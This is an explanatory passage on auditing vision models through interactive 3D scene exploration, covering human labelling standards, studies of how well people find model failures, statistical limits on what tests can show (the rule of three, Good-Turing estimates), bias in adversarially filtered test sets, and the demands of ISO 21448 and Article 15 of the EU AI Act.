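Perturber's half-morphed animals are themselves ambiguous, but some labels for them are still wrong. Suppose 100 people label shapes morphed between a dog and a cat. For the shape that is 20% cat, 97 people answer "dog", and for the one that is 50% cat, they split evenly between "dog" and "cat". If a tester accepts any label that at least 20 people chose, a model that outputs "cat" fails on the first shape but not on the second, while one that outputs "teapot" fails on both.

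The same approach works for an untextured dog or a badly lit room. The tester accepts a set of reasonable labels instead of a single correct one, and counts an answer as a failure only if it falls outside that set. The cut-off of 20 people is arbitrary, so the tester should choose it before looking at the model's answers.

### Collecting human labels

The share of images that count as fair depends heavily on how much human agreement a tester requires. *GestaltBench* (2026), which tests whether models can combine local details into a whole picture, asked people to answer in their own words. For 107 of 120 sampled images, at least one person answered correctly, but the majority vote was correct for only 80. Requiring a correct majority instead of one correct answer would therefore discard a third of the sample rather than about a ninth. These aren't 3D scenes, but testers face the same choice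 with any unusual image.

The wording of the question put to human checkers matters too. Voxel51's *ImageNet-D*, an article about a set of synthetic test images, describes how 679 paid workers checked whether each picture showed the intended object. They answered whether they could recognise the named object in the image and whether someone could use the pictured item as that object. The second question helps with items that look odd but still work, such as a mug with an unusual surface. The workers' agreement was 91.09%, and the tasks included clear examples to catch careless answers.

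However, both questions tell the worker what to look for. Someone who wouldn't have recognised a dark disc as a frying pan seen from below may agree once the label is suggested. A better test of whether a picture is recognisable is to ask several people to name the object, with no time limit. A tester can then reveal the intended label and ask whether it fits. Images that people accept only after this hint belong in a separate group, because a model that gets them wrong has failed at something people also find difficult.

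Some questions need a different standard because people also sometimes get them wrong. In the turntable test by Wang and colleagues, people misjudged the rough size of a rotation about 11% of the time, so a single wrong answer from a model is weak evidence of a failure. The tester has to compare the model's error rate with people's.

### Plausible scenes and common scenes

A scene can be absurd even when the right answer is obvious. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) describes an influential experiment in which researchers pasted rendered objects onto unrelated photographs, so that a boat or a table might float above a landscape. People still recognised the objects reasonably well. A model that fails on such a picture has made a real error, but that error may not occur in use.

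Testers can ask people to rate how plausible a scene is. *Be More Specific* (2025), for example, uses a realism scale on which people rate an object's shape and texture separately. At the bottom of the scale, shapes are distorted or nonsensical, and further up they closely resemble real objects. Separate ratings help because a misshapen hammer needs a different repair from a well-shaped one with a badly rendered surface. But these ratings measure whether an object looks real, so a boat floating in midair could get top marks for both shape and texture. Testers also need to ask whether the arrangement could occur, and people who know the place where the model will be used can judge that better.

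Even a plausible scene may be very rare. If q_k is the share of scenes of type k that the model meets in use, and e_k is its error rate on them, its overall error rate is

error rate in use = Σ_k q_k · e_k

Suppose 2% of the buses a roadside camera records are at a steep angle, and the model gets 10% of those wrong. That makes 200 errors per 100,000 buses. If one bus in 100,000 is upside down and the model always gets it wrong, that adds one error. A search for the most dramatic failure would find the upside-down bus first, although fixing the errors at steep angles would prevent far more mistakes.

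Harm matters as well as frequency, because misreading an overturned bus could cause a serious accident. A tester can multiply each term by the harm an error would cause, though estimates of harm are usually rough.

The frequencies also depend on where the camera is. Yuan and Zhang tested patches on traffic signs in 28 driving scenes and found that the attacks weakened more when the view changed in some directions than in others. They attribute this to cars passing roadside signs along a one-sided path. A test that sampled all directions equally would include many views that drivers rarely have, so its average could be misleadingly high or low.

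Recordings from the model's actual use are the best source for estimating how often each type of scene occurs, but a new product may not have any. A tester can still report the error rate for each type of scene. Someone who later learns how common those scenes are can calculate the overall error rate without repeating the test.

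## How reliable are people at finding failures by exploring?

People with a good tool can find failures that automatic methods miss, but they are much less reliable at describing what those failures have in common. In one comparison, models failed two to four times as often on groups of images put together by people as on groups put together by software. In another study, only about half of people's explanations of where a model does badly held up on new images. These studies used photographs, web pages and data tables, so they apply only indirectly to tools that change 3D scenes.

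### Searching for failures among photographs

The best evidence for exploration comes from *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022), which tested a tool called AdaVision with 40 people. AdaVision retrieves existing photographs from LAION-5B, a collection of about 5 billion web images, rather than altering scenes.

In AdaVision, the user types a description, such as "stop sign", and CLIP finds photographs that match it. AdaVision runs the model under test on these photographs, and the user marks each answer as right or wrong, or the photograph as off-topic. The next search combines the description with up to three of the labelled photographs, preferably ones on which the model failed. If an object detector misses two signs partly covered in snow, the next batch will probably contain more snowy signs, and the user can narrow the description to match.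 A language model, GPT-3, suggests other groups of photographs to try.

All participants had taken at least one graduate-level course in machine learning or a related field. Sixteen tested an image classifier, sixteen tested a commercial object detector, and eight tested a model that writes captions. Each participant did one round with the full tool and one with a version that searched by text alone, in random order, and each round lasted 15 or 20 minutes. A group counted as a weakness once it contained eight or ten failures, depending on the task, and participants then had to move on to another.

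| Result | Full AdaVision | Text search only |
|---|---|---|
| People who found at least one weakness | 28 of 40 | 16 of 40 |
| People who found two or more | 12 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Average difficulty, from 1 (easy) to 5 | 3.05 | 4.10 |

Users also found nearly twice as many failures with the full tool. For example, they noticed that the classifier often labelled pictures of kitchen worktops as "microwave" when no microwave was present.

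A person explored in both rounds, so the difference between the rounds shows how much the software's suggestions helped. With text search, 24 of 40 trained people found no weakness of the required size, even though they could search billions of photographs and see the model's answers, so people using other tools may also miss failures.

### People compared with automatic grouping

Gao and colleagues also compared AdaVision's groups with those from Domino, a program that sorts a model's errors into clusters and writes a caption for each. Each method supplied 30 descriptions, five for each of six kinds of object. The researchers then collected up to 50 new photographs per description and measured how often two classifiers failed on them.

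| Source of the description | Failures, ViT-H/14 (%) | Failures, ResNet-50 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AdaVision users | 28.47 | 56.93 |
| Domino, first captioning method | 8.60 | 20.44 |
| Domino, second captioning method | 7.33 | 25.45 |
| Only the object's name | 1.33 | 15.70 |

Vision models failed 2.2 to 3.9 times as often on the AdaVision groups as on Domino's. The table already excludes Domino's unusable captions, such as "a photo of skiing at sandal", which made up 62% of the total with one captioning method and 33% with the other.

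However, AdaVision's users could search 5 billion photographs, while Domino worked only with ImageNet's validation set, which has 50 images per class. At ViT-H/14's overall error rate, Domino would have about six errors per class to sort into five clusters. Some of AdaVision's advantage therefore probably came from the larger collection rather than human judgement. One of the researchers also ran extra sessions for objects that the user study hadn't covered.

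The groups did describe real patterns. Further training on 600 images from these groups raised ViT-H/14's accuracy on new images of the same kind from 72.6% to 91.2%, while training on 600 ordinary pictures of the objects raised it only to 82.5%.

### Paying people to find confident mistakes

A model's most worrying mistakes are often the ones it makes with high confidence, because a system that sends only uncertain cases to a person won't catch them. Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* calls these mistakes "unknown unknowns". This is different from an "unknown failure", since a confident mistake may already be well documented.

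In a 2011 experiment, *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost) paid online workers to find such mistakes in two classifiers of web pages, one for hate speech and one for adult content. The payment for each page that a classifier got wrong rose with the classifier's confidence, up to 50 cents. Other people checked the pages before the payment became final.

The researchers compared the pages that workers submitted with a random sample containing equal numbers of pages from each level of confidence, which finds more errors than plain random sampling because it includes more uncertain cases. For hate speech, the classifier was wrong on 27% of the submitted pages and 9% of the sampled pages. For adult content, the figures were just over 25% and 16%. In a quarter of the errors that workers found, the classifier was completely confident that the page was harmless.

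The percentages don't compare equal amounts of effort, though. Workers saw the classifier's answer before deciding whether to submit a page, so they could discard pages it got right. Attenberg and colleagues don't count those discarded pages, so someone who looked at 50 pages to find one error might still have a high success rate.

People have the clearest advantage over random search when the important cases are rare. Suppose one page in 1,000 contains hate speech and the classifier misses 5% of those pages. A random search would need to check about 20,000 pages to find one missed case, while a person can look directly for the kinds of pages the classifier might miss. A tester can do the same with scenes, by placing a mug in a sink full of dishes instead of waiting for a program to generate that arrangement at random.

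*Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification* describes a public challenge in 2020 that offered the same kind of reward to people who found photographs that image classifiers get wrong.

### Are the patterns people report real?

Finding a wrong answer is easier than working out when a model goes wrong. *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis* (Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) measured how often people see patterns that aren't there. The researchers gave 28 students charts of data about shopping or sleep and up to 15 minutes to write down any reliable observations. They had generated the data, so they knew which observations were true.

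The students made 155 observations. *Towards Accessible Data Analysis* (Zgraggen, 2018), a fuller account of the study, reports that on average only 37.5% of a student's observations were correct. The students were wrong in 74% of their claims that a pattern existed. Students with 1,000 records did not do significantly better than those with 300.

These error rates depend partly on how few real patterns there were. Each attribute in the sleep data was related to only one of the other nine, so 40 of the 45 possible pairs were unrelated. Someone who picked pairs at random and called them related would have been wrong 89% of the time. Claims about a vision model with many large weaknesses would probably be right more often.

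Rendered scenes have less noise than survey data, because the same scene normally gets the same answer every time. But chance still affects which scenes a tester sees. Suppose a classifier gets 20% of mug pictures wrong regardless of the background, and a tester tries five random poses in front of each of 20 backgrounds. There is a 70% chance that at least one background will show three or more failures out of five. The tester may then report that this background causes errors, although it has no effect.

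### Explaining a group of failures

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether people can explain failures that software has already grouped for them. The 15 participants were computer science students who knew some machine learning. For each of 12 groups of 20 photographs, each participant wrote down where they thought the model did badly. The model was a ResNet-18 trained to detect everyday objects.

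To check an explanation, the researchers looked for other photographs that matched it and calculated

gap = accuracy on all photographs of the object − accuracy on the matching photographs

An explanation counted as correct if the gap was at least 20 percentage points. The team found enough photographs to check 136 of the 180 explanations, and 70 of those 136 (51%) were correct.

| How the group was made | Correct explanations (%) |
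|---|---|
| Random errors | 35 |
| PlaneSpot, a clustering program | 49 |
| Domino | 73 |

Only Domino was significantly better than random errors. The individual verdicts are also uncertain, because some gaps were measured on as few as 15 matching photographs. If the model's true accuracy on a group is 50%, an estimate from 15 photographs will typically be off by about 13 percentage points.

Domino did much better here than in the comparison with AdaVision, probably in part because people, not software, wrote the descriptions this time. The ResNet-18 probably also made more errors for Domino to analyze than the much stronger ViT-H/14 did.

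An explanation that fitted most of the photographs in a group was no more likely to be right. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs matched, 60% of explanations were correct, compared with 61% for all the Domino and PlaneSpot groups. Johnson and colleagues suspect that this is because the programs are designed to collect errors. Suppose a classifier gets 30% of all mugs wrong, and the same 30% of mugs on wooden tables. If a program gathers 20 errors that all show wooden tables, the table will look like the cause, because the viewer doesn't see the 70% of mugs on wooden tables that the classifier got right.

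With a 3D tool, a tester can easily check for this kind of mistake by replacing the wooden table with a glass one and rendering the same mugs again. The tester can also render the matching images that Johnson and colleagues could not find for 44 of the explanations.

### What explorers tend to overlook

People usually start with problems they already know about. In *Faulty or Ready?*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 practitioners with at least three years of relevant work experience, asking how they would decide whether a model that recognises rooms was ready to help blind people. The model was trained on polished photographs from the web, but its users would take their own pictures at home.

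Only two of the 18 people interviewed suggested that natural changes, such as darker rooms, might cause errors, and six mentioned confident mistakes. Among those with medium or high experience in computer vision, 75% discussed looking for hidden problems only when prompted. The interviews concerned an imaginary project and lasted about an hour, so the same people might be more thorough at work. *fAIlureNotes* (Moore, Liao and Subramonyam, 2023) describes interviews with ten designers, who also found it difficult and slow to look for a model's limitations in advance.

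A tester who has read that classifiers rely on texture may begin by removing a dog's texture and never try lowering the camera. The five people in the Perturber study had similar research interests, so they probably suspected many of the same failures.

An early success can also narrow the search. In the first versions of *Beat the Machine*, the researchers wanted workers to find hate speech that the classifier had missed. Workers mostly submitted harmless pages that it had flagged as hate speech, which were much easier to find. The researchers fixed this by giving each type of error its own task. Similarly, someone testing a model on a mug may discover that turning the mug upside down always causes an error, then spend the rest of the session on upside-down mugs and never change the lighting.

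People also tend to report what looked interesting and leave out the rest. Zgraggen and colleagues replayed each session with the student and asked what they had been comparing. Students made an average of 22 comparisons that they did not report and five or six that they did, according to *Human-in-the-loop Data Analytics*, a set of course slides about the study by Garg and Wang (2022). A tester may likewise remember that the model failed on a mug in front of a red wall but forget four other red backgrounds where it was right.

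Combinations are easy to miss because there are so many. With 20 sliders and five settings each, changing one slider at a time from the starting scene gives 80 new scenes. Changing two at a time gives another 3,040. At ten seconds per scene, the single changes take about 13 minutes and the pairs more than eight hours. A tester could easily miss a failure like the one with the orange in 3DB, which needed one particular zoom and background.

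Even when people see the same failures, they often explain them differently. Johnson and colleagues showed each group of photographs to three people. All three gave the same explanation for only 25% of the Domino and PlaneSpot groups, and all three gave different explanations for 30%. If a model failed on several pictures of a mug, one tester might blame the dim light, another the hidden handle and a third the cluttered table.

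### Making exploration more reliable

The simplest improvement is for the 3D tool to save the scene parameters and the model's answer after every change, so testers don't have to rely on memory. The record shows how many red backgrounds a tester tried and which sliders they never moved.

The tester should then check each explanation on new scenes. In the interviews by Balayn and colleagues, only three of the 18 practitioners described testing an explanation directly, for example by masking part of a picture to see whether the prediction changed. Most retrained the model with a possible fix and looked for an improvement, which takes longer and doesn't clearly show what caused the failure. With a 3D tool, testers who blame the light, the handle and the table can change one of them at a time to find out which causes the failure.

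Several people working independently will usually find more failures than one person. If five people each independently have a 30% chance of noticing a weakness, there is an 83% chance that at least one of them will notice it (1 − 0.7⁵). The benefit is smaller if they all have the same training and try the same things. A team could include someone who knows the place where the model will be used, such as a warehouse worker for a robot that handles parcels.

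Suggestions can lead people to scenes they would not have thought of. Of the 34 AdaVision users who tried GPT-3's suggestions, 24 found them helpful. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* gives crowd workers simple rules that approximate how a model makes its confident predictions, to help them start looking for its confident mistakes. Johnson and colleagues recommend showing people examples that contradict their explanation of a failure, since most tools retrieve examples similar to those people already have. If a user says a model fails in dim light, a 3D tool could render ten more dim scenes chosen at random, including any that the model gets right.

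Asking more specific questions may also help. *Odds and Insights* (Sarma, Pu and colleagues, 2024) reports that Battle and Heer gave people focused questions about data and found an error rate of at most 25%, far below the rate in Zgraggen and colleagues' study. Battle and Heer's participants may also have been more skilled.

The display can also affect people's judgement. Sarma and colleagues paid people to pick profitable sales regions from 12 to 20 graphs, each based on only 20 of a region's 200 stores. People who saw just the individual stores did worse than a rule that tested each region separately. Those who also saw how uncertain the average was did better than the rule. A scene tool could similarly show that three failures in five renders are consistent with a true failure rate from about 15% to 95%.

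Language-model agents could do much of this work, since they can already operate simulators such as LychSim. An agent can try hundreds of combinations and save every result. But like people, it may look first for known weaknesses, because it has learned from published descriptions of them, and five copies of the same model would not explore independently of each other. An agent that sees only failures could also, like a person, blame the wooden table unless its instructions require it to check the successes too.

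A fair test of a person or an agent should include a comparison with a random search that takes the same amount of time. The Perturber study had no such comparison. One group of testers could use the sliders for half an hour, while another spent half an hour looking through failures from randomly chosen scenes. Each tester would describe up to five conditions in which the model does badly, and the organisers would render 200 new scenes for each description to check whether the failure rate was higher. They could also plant a few weaknesses in the model beforehand, as Shu and colleagues did, and count how many each group found.

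## What can an audit conclude from exploration?

Exploration can show that a model fails in a particular scene, but not how often it fails in use. A session that finds no failures doesn't show that the model is safe. To estimate a failure rate, an auditor has to test a random sample of scenes afterwards, and even a low rate doesn't rule out rare failures. Under ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, some hazards can remain unknown as long as developers show that vehicles are unlikely enough to encounter them.

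### Three claims and the evidence each one needs

After an afternoon with a tool like Perturber, an auditor might want to make any of these claims about a model that labels household objects.

| Claim | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| A failure exists | The model calls this mug a bucket when it holds water | One confirmed scene |
| The failure has a certain rate | The model mislabels about 6% of mugs on kitchen tables | A random sample from a stated range of scenes |
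| No serious failure remains | The model never mistakes a mug for something dangerous | A check of every relevant scene, or a proof that covers them all |

A scene is a confirmed failure if people agree that the model's answer is wrong and the model gives the same answer on a second render. To make a claim about real mugs, the auditor also needs to test the model on a photograph, because some failures on rendered scenes don't occur with real objects.

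A single confirmed failure is enough to disprove a developer's claim that a model recognises mugs from every angle. But it doesn't show how often the model fails, which could be on one mug in ten or one in a million.

### How little of the scene space a session covers

Twenty sliders with five settings each give about 95 trillion possible scenes, which would take about 300,000 years to show at ten frames a second. An hour of exploration at that rate shows at most 36,000 of them, or about one in 2.6 billion.

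These figures exaggerate the problem, because many of the scenes look almost the same and many would never occur in use. A more useful measure of coverage is the share of scenes in actual use that resemble something the auditor has tested. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, propose a measure of the opposite, the share of situations in use for which there are too few examples:

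B(τ) = Σ_x P(x) · [1 if N(x) < τ, otherwise 0]

Here P(x) is how often situation x occurs in use, N(x) is the number of examples of it in the data, and τ is the smallest number of examples the tester considers enough.

They tried it on recordings from motion sensors worn by two people, cut into 1,533 short windows. Sorted by activity alone, the data contained 14 situations. Adding six levels of sensor tilt raised this to 44, and adding three levels of movement intensity raised it to 78. When they divided the data more finely, about 95% of the probability belonged to situations with fewer than five examples.

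They found the same 95% in a set of 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis, and take this as a sign that the method works generally. But the figure depends on how finely someone divides the situations, from one big category, which leaves no blind spots, to a separate category for every example, which makes everything a blind spot. An auditor who reports such a figure therefore has to report the categories too.

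The measure is still useful for showing how much untested scenes could matter. Overall accuracy is

accuracy = (1 − B) × accuracy on covered scenes + B × accuracy on the rest

If a model is 95% accurate on the covered scenes and 30% of scenes in use are not covered, its overall accuracy could be anywhere from 66.5% to 96.5%.

### When a random test finds no failures

If a model fails on a share p of scenes, the chance that n random scenes contain no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, we set this chance to 5%:

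(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If n random scenes contain no failure, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. This is called the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The limit is about 1% for 300 scenes, 0.1% for 3,000, and 0.001% for 300,000. At the speed Leclerc and colleagues report for 3DB, rendering 300,000 scenes would take about 50 minutes.

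However, the limit applies only to the kind of scene in the sample. If every render had bright light, the result doesn't apply to dark rooms. More renders also can't expose a failure that doesn't appear in rendered images. And at a failure rate just under 0.001%, a system that classifies a million pictures a day would still make almost ten errors daily, so a clean sample doesn't support the claim that no serious failure remains.

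The rule doesn't apply to the 36,000 frames of an interactive session, where it would give a limit of 0.008%, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical and the person decides where to look. Dragging the camera slowly past one mug produces hundreds of pictures of a single situation. If a model fails on every dark scene and 5% of scenes in use are dark, a tester who never touches the lighting slider will see no failures, however long the session lasts. A random sample of 100 scenes would include at least one dark scene 99.4% of the time.

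Steering can also make a model look worse than it is. Someone who finds a problem and keeps testing similar scenes may record 40 failures in 100 scenes, but this doesn't mean the model fails on 40% of scenes in general.

### Estimating what a test has not yet met

When a random test does find failures, they give a clue to what it has missed. If every kind of failure turned up many times, there are probably few kinds left to find. If most kinds turned up only once, there are probably more. The Good-Turing estimate makes this precise:

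chance that the next scene shows a new type of result ≈ f₁ / n

where n is the number of random scenes and f₁ is the number of types that occurred exactly once. Here is an invented example with 200 random scenes of mugs.

| Type of result | Scenes |
|---|---|
| Correct | 180 |
| Wrong in dim light | 9 |
| Wrong with the handle hidden | 6 |
| Wrong from below | 2 |
| Wrong with part of the mug outside the picture | 1 |
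| Wrong with a hand in front of the mug | 1 |
| Wrong in front of a mirror | 1 |

Three types occurred once each, so the estimate is 3/200, or 1.5%. About 15 of the next 1,000 random scenes should show a failure type that isn't in the table. The estimate depends on how the tester sorts the failures. If the hand and the cropped mug both count as "mug partly hidden", only the mirror type occurred once, and the estimate falls to 0.5%.

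*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies this idea to fuzzers, programs that test other software by feeding it huge numbers of semi-random inputs and checking for crashes. Böhme compares a fuzzer to an ecologist who catches insects in a rainforest and wants to know how many species are still undiscovered. Each input corresponds to an insect, and the path the software takes through its code while processing that input corresponds to the insect's species.

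In one example, a fuzzer called AFL tested a library that reads image files. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had occurred exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, the estimate was about 0.8 in a million, and there had been no crashes. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that if a test has exposed no error, this estimate is an upper limit on the chance that the next input exposes one. This is because a crash would have to take a new path, and most new paths are harmless.

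This advantage is harder to get with vision models. An ordinary image classifier performs the same sequence of operations on every picture, so it has no distinct code paths to count. The tester can count kinds of failure instead, but if the test finds none, the estimate is zero, which is too optimistic. The rule of three is a better guide in that case.

A related formula, f₁²/(2f₂), estimates how many types are still unseen, where f₂ is the number of types that occurred twice. For the mugs, this gives 9/2, or four to five more kinds of failure. This estimate is less dependable. In Böhme's example, after 12 hours it implied a total of about 6,400 paths, and after 24 hours about 5,200. The fuzzer had found 5,392 by the end of a week, so the 24-hour estimate was too low and the 12-hour estimate was probably too high.

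The chance of something new is easier to estimate, but small tests still leave a lot of uncertainty. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) states a guarantee from McAllester and Ortiz (2003), which says that with 95% confidence the error is at most

1/n + 2.42 · √(ln 80 / n)

The error bound is 36 percentage points for 200 scenes, 5 for 10,000, and 0.5 for a million. The typical error is much smaller, because the bound has to hold for every possible distribution of types.

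The guarantee also requires independent samples from a fixed distribution, which free exploration doesn't provide. Someone who sees the mirror failure will naturally try ten more mirrors. The mirror failure then no longer counts as a single case, so the estimate falls, although the tester has learned nothing about other kinds of scene.

Search programs that follow up on failures cause the same problem, though it may not always be severe. AFL also adapts to what it finds, and Böhme reports reasonably accurate estimates for it on six programs over a combined 8.2 months of testing. But a related forecast for the image library was far off at one point. After ten minutes, the forecast was that AFL would have run 71.7% of the library's code five minutes later, but it had actually run 83.3%. Böhme attributes the jump to AFL's adaptive sampling. All of these estimates cover only the inputs that AFL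 can generate, just as an estimate for a scene tool covers only the settings that the tool can vary.

### Twenty looks at the same model

Many researchers call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. A tester who makes one comparison where there is no real effect therefore has a 5% chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent comparisons, the chance of at least one false alarm is

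1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

The simplest correction is to divide the threshold by the number of comparisons. With a threshold of 0.25% for each of the 20, the overall chance of a false alarm falls to 4.9%. But the tester then needs nearly twice as many scenes to keep the same chance of detecting a real effect.

After free exploration, testers can't divide the significance threshold by the number of comparisons they made, because they forget most of them. It is better to use the session only to choose hypotheses, then test those on scenes that played no part in suggesting them. If the session produced five hypotheses, the tester can divide a 5% threshold by five and test each at 1%.

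### How 3DB's mug became an experiment

The mug study by Leclerc and colleagues shows how quickly a tester can move from an observation to a measurement. It began with 3DB's heatmap of the mug's surface, which showed that the model was less accurate when the inside was in view.

The heatmap didn't show why, so the team looked at ImageNet's photographs of mugs and noticed that the mugs usually had coffee in them, while the virtual mug was empty. Perhaps the ResNet-18 had learned to use the coffee as a clue.

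To test this, they wrote a control for the mug's contents and ran a grid search over mixtures of water, milk and coffee, using only viewpoints that showed the mug's inside. The label stayed the same for every mixture at only 20.7% of these viewpoints. The model was most likely to answer "coffee mug" when the mug held coffee, and adding water or milk shifted its answers towards labels such as "bucket", "cup" and "pill bottle". One team member went from hypothesis to results in less than a day.

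The experiment shows that the liquid can change this model's label for this mug, since nothing else in the scene changed. The 20.7% is harder to interpret because it counts label changes, not errors. The model rarely recognised this mug even in plain renders, so many of the changes may have been from one wrong label to another, and "cup" is hardly a wrong label for a mug. The percentage also depends on how many mixtures the team tried, because each one gave the label another chance to change.

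The result also doesn't fully explain the heatmap. If missing coffee caused the drop in accuracy, the model should be about as accurate when the mug is filled with coffee as when its inside is hidden. Comparing those two accuracies would test this.

### Turning the mug result into an audit finding

An auditor who wanted to report the effect would write down one hypothesis before rendering anything, for example that the model recognises mugs less often when they hold milk than when they hold coffee. "The contents matter" would be too vague, because almost any result would fit it. The auditor would also fix the number of scenes in advance, to avoid stopping as soon as the result looks good.

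The scenes should come from a distribution that matches the model's use. A grid gives every viewpoint equal weight, but a kitchen robot mostly sees mugs on tables from above and to one side. The auditor can draw camera angles and distances from recordings of actual use or, if there are none, choose plausible ranges and publish them.

The mugs should be new, and there should be many of them. Rendering one mug a thousand times gives a precise answer about that mug but very little information about others. If each of several mugs appears in m scenes, N scenes in total are worth only about

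N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones, where ρ measures how similar the results for the same mug are, from 0 (no more alike than results for different mugs) to 1 (identical). With ρ = 0.3, 20 mugs in 100 scenes each are worth about 65 independent scenes. Using 200 mugs in 10 scenes each takes the same number of renders but is worth about 540.

Suppose the auditor uses 200 new mugs in one random scene each, and renders every scene once with coffee and once with milk.

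| | Right with milk | Wrong with milk |
|---|---|---|
| Right with coffee | 120 | 34 |
| Wrong with coffee | 10 | 36 |

The model is right 77% of the time with coffee and 65% with milk. The difference is (34 − 10)/200, or 12 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 6 to 18. Even the low end of this interval would be a noticeable effect. With an interval from −2 to 26, the average difference would still be 12 points, but the auditor could not rule out that milk makes no difference.

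The auditor can then run the same 400 images through other models, as the Perturber team did when it checked its findings on a ResNet-50. If only one model has trouble with milk, the developer can look for a cause in that model. If many do, the cause may be something they share, such as training photographs in which mugs nearly always contain coffee.

### Why failures found on one model can't rank another

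Suppose two equally good models, A and B, each fail on 100 of the same 1,000 random scenes, and they share 50 of those failures. A tester who searches for A's failures and collects all 100 will find that A scores 0% on them and B scores 50%. If the tester had searched for B's failures instead, A would have looked better.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured this effect with 18 language models and four sets of questions. For each model in turn, they trained simple classifiers on its internal representations of the questions, then made the tests harder by removing the questions these classifiers usually got right. They then ranked all 18 models on the remaining questions.

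The ranking changed depending on which model was used to filter the questions. The filtering model never moved up, and all but the weakest filtering model dropped several places. On one question set, most models scored 80–90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. These scores were so low and close together that a few questions could change the order. Filtering also left a higher proportion of questions on which human annotators disagreed. A search for failures in 3D scenes may also collect views that people can't identify.

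In a smaller test, Phang and colleagues looked at questions that people had written to fool a model, which is closer to interactive exploration. In two rounds of one such dataset, people wrote the questions to fool RoBERTa-Large. Most other models did no better than guessing on these questions, while RoBERTa-Large did markedly worse than guessing.

ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 photographs from *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), has the same bias. The paper started with downloaded photographs and removed every one that its ResNet-50 models classified correctly. This left 8,925 of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, from which 80 were chosen by hand. Many other models also do badly on the remaining pictures, so the set is a useful hard test. But the ResNet-50s used for the filtering must score zero on it, so comparing another model's score with theirs can't establish whether that model is better.

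An auditor can compare models fairly by testing them all on the same random scenes. To compare worst cases, the auditor can search for each model's failures separately, using the same program and number of renders, and compare how often the searches succeed. Perturber shows users two models side by side, so a collection of their findings should state which model the users were trying to make fail.

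### What ISO 21448 asks about unknown hazards

ISO 21448 covers dangers that can arise even when every part of a car works as designed, such as a camera system failing to recognise a pedestrian in low sunlight. The standard calls this the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. A draft from ISO (2021) lists poor robustness to varied sensor input or surroundings as one possible cause, and applies this to machine learning too.

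*STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) summarises the procedure. Developers specify what the vehicle should do and where, decide how much risk is acceptable, and look for weaknesses and the conditions that trigger them. They test the known unsafe scenarios (clause 10) and explore to find unknown ones (clause 11). They then evaluate the remaining risk (clause 12) and, after release, watch for new problems on the road (clause 13).

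ISO's published edition (2022) devotes part of clause 11 to the remaining risk from unknown hazardous scenarios. *Automotive Industry Insights*, from the industry standards body ASAM, describes the goal as showing that the vehicle behaves safely in known scenarios and is sufficiently unlikely to meet further unsafe ones. A list of failures from an exploratory session can't establish that likelihood because it is a rate. If a developer accepted one serious accident per 100 million kilometres, the rule of three would require 300 million kilometres of representative driving without a serious accident.

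*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that finding enough of the unknown hazards may cost too much if there are very many rare ones. Suppose 10,000 conditions each cause a dangerous error once per 100 million kilometres. Together they cause an error every 10,000 kilometres. Fixing one condition removes only 0.01% of the risk, and finding half of them takes about 69 million kilometres of driving.

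The 2022 edition is still in use. BSI's catalogue lists the British version, *BS ISO 21448* (2022), as current but under review. An ISO project page (2026) shows that a revision reached the working-draft stage on 3 July 2026.

### What Article 15 of the EU AI Act asks

The EU AI Act sets rules for AI systems according to their risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and perform consistently throughout their lifetime. They must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Developers must guard against adversarial examples where appropriate.

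Article 15 sets no maximum failure rate and doesn't specify which scenes a developer must test. It requires the instructions for use to include the system's accuracy and how the developer measured it, but doesn't explicitly require the same for robustness. It also calls for the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods for both accuracy and robustness.

Technical standards are meant to supply the missing detail. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that a developer who follows the harmonised standards counts as meeting the Act's requirements. These standards were still being prepared in early 2025. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, says that their delay has made compliance more burdensome than expected.

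The amendment, which postpones the high-risk rules, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page. Article 15 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I. Systems on the market before the relevant date generally have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.
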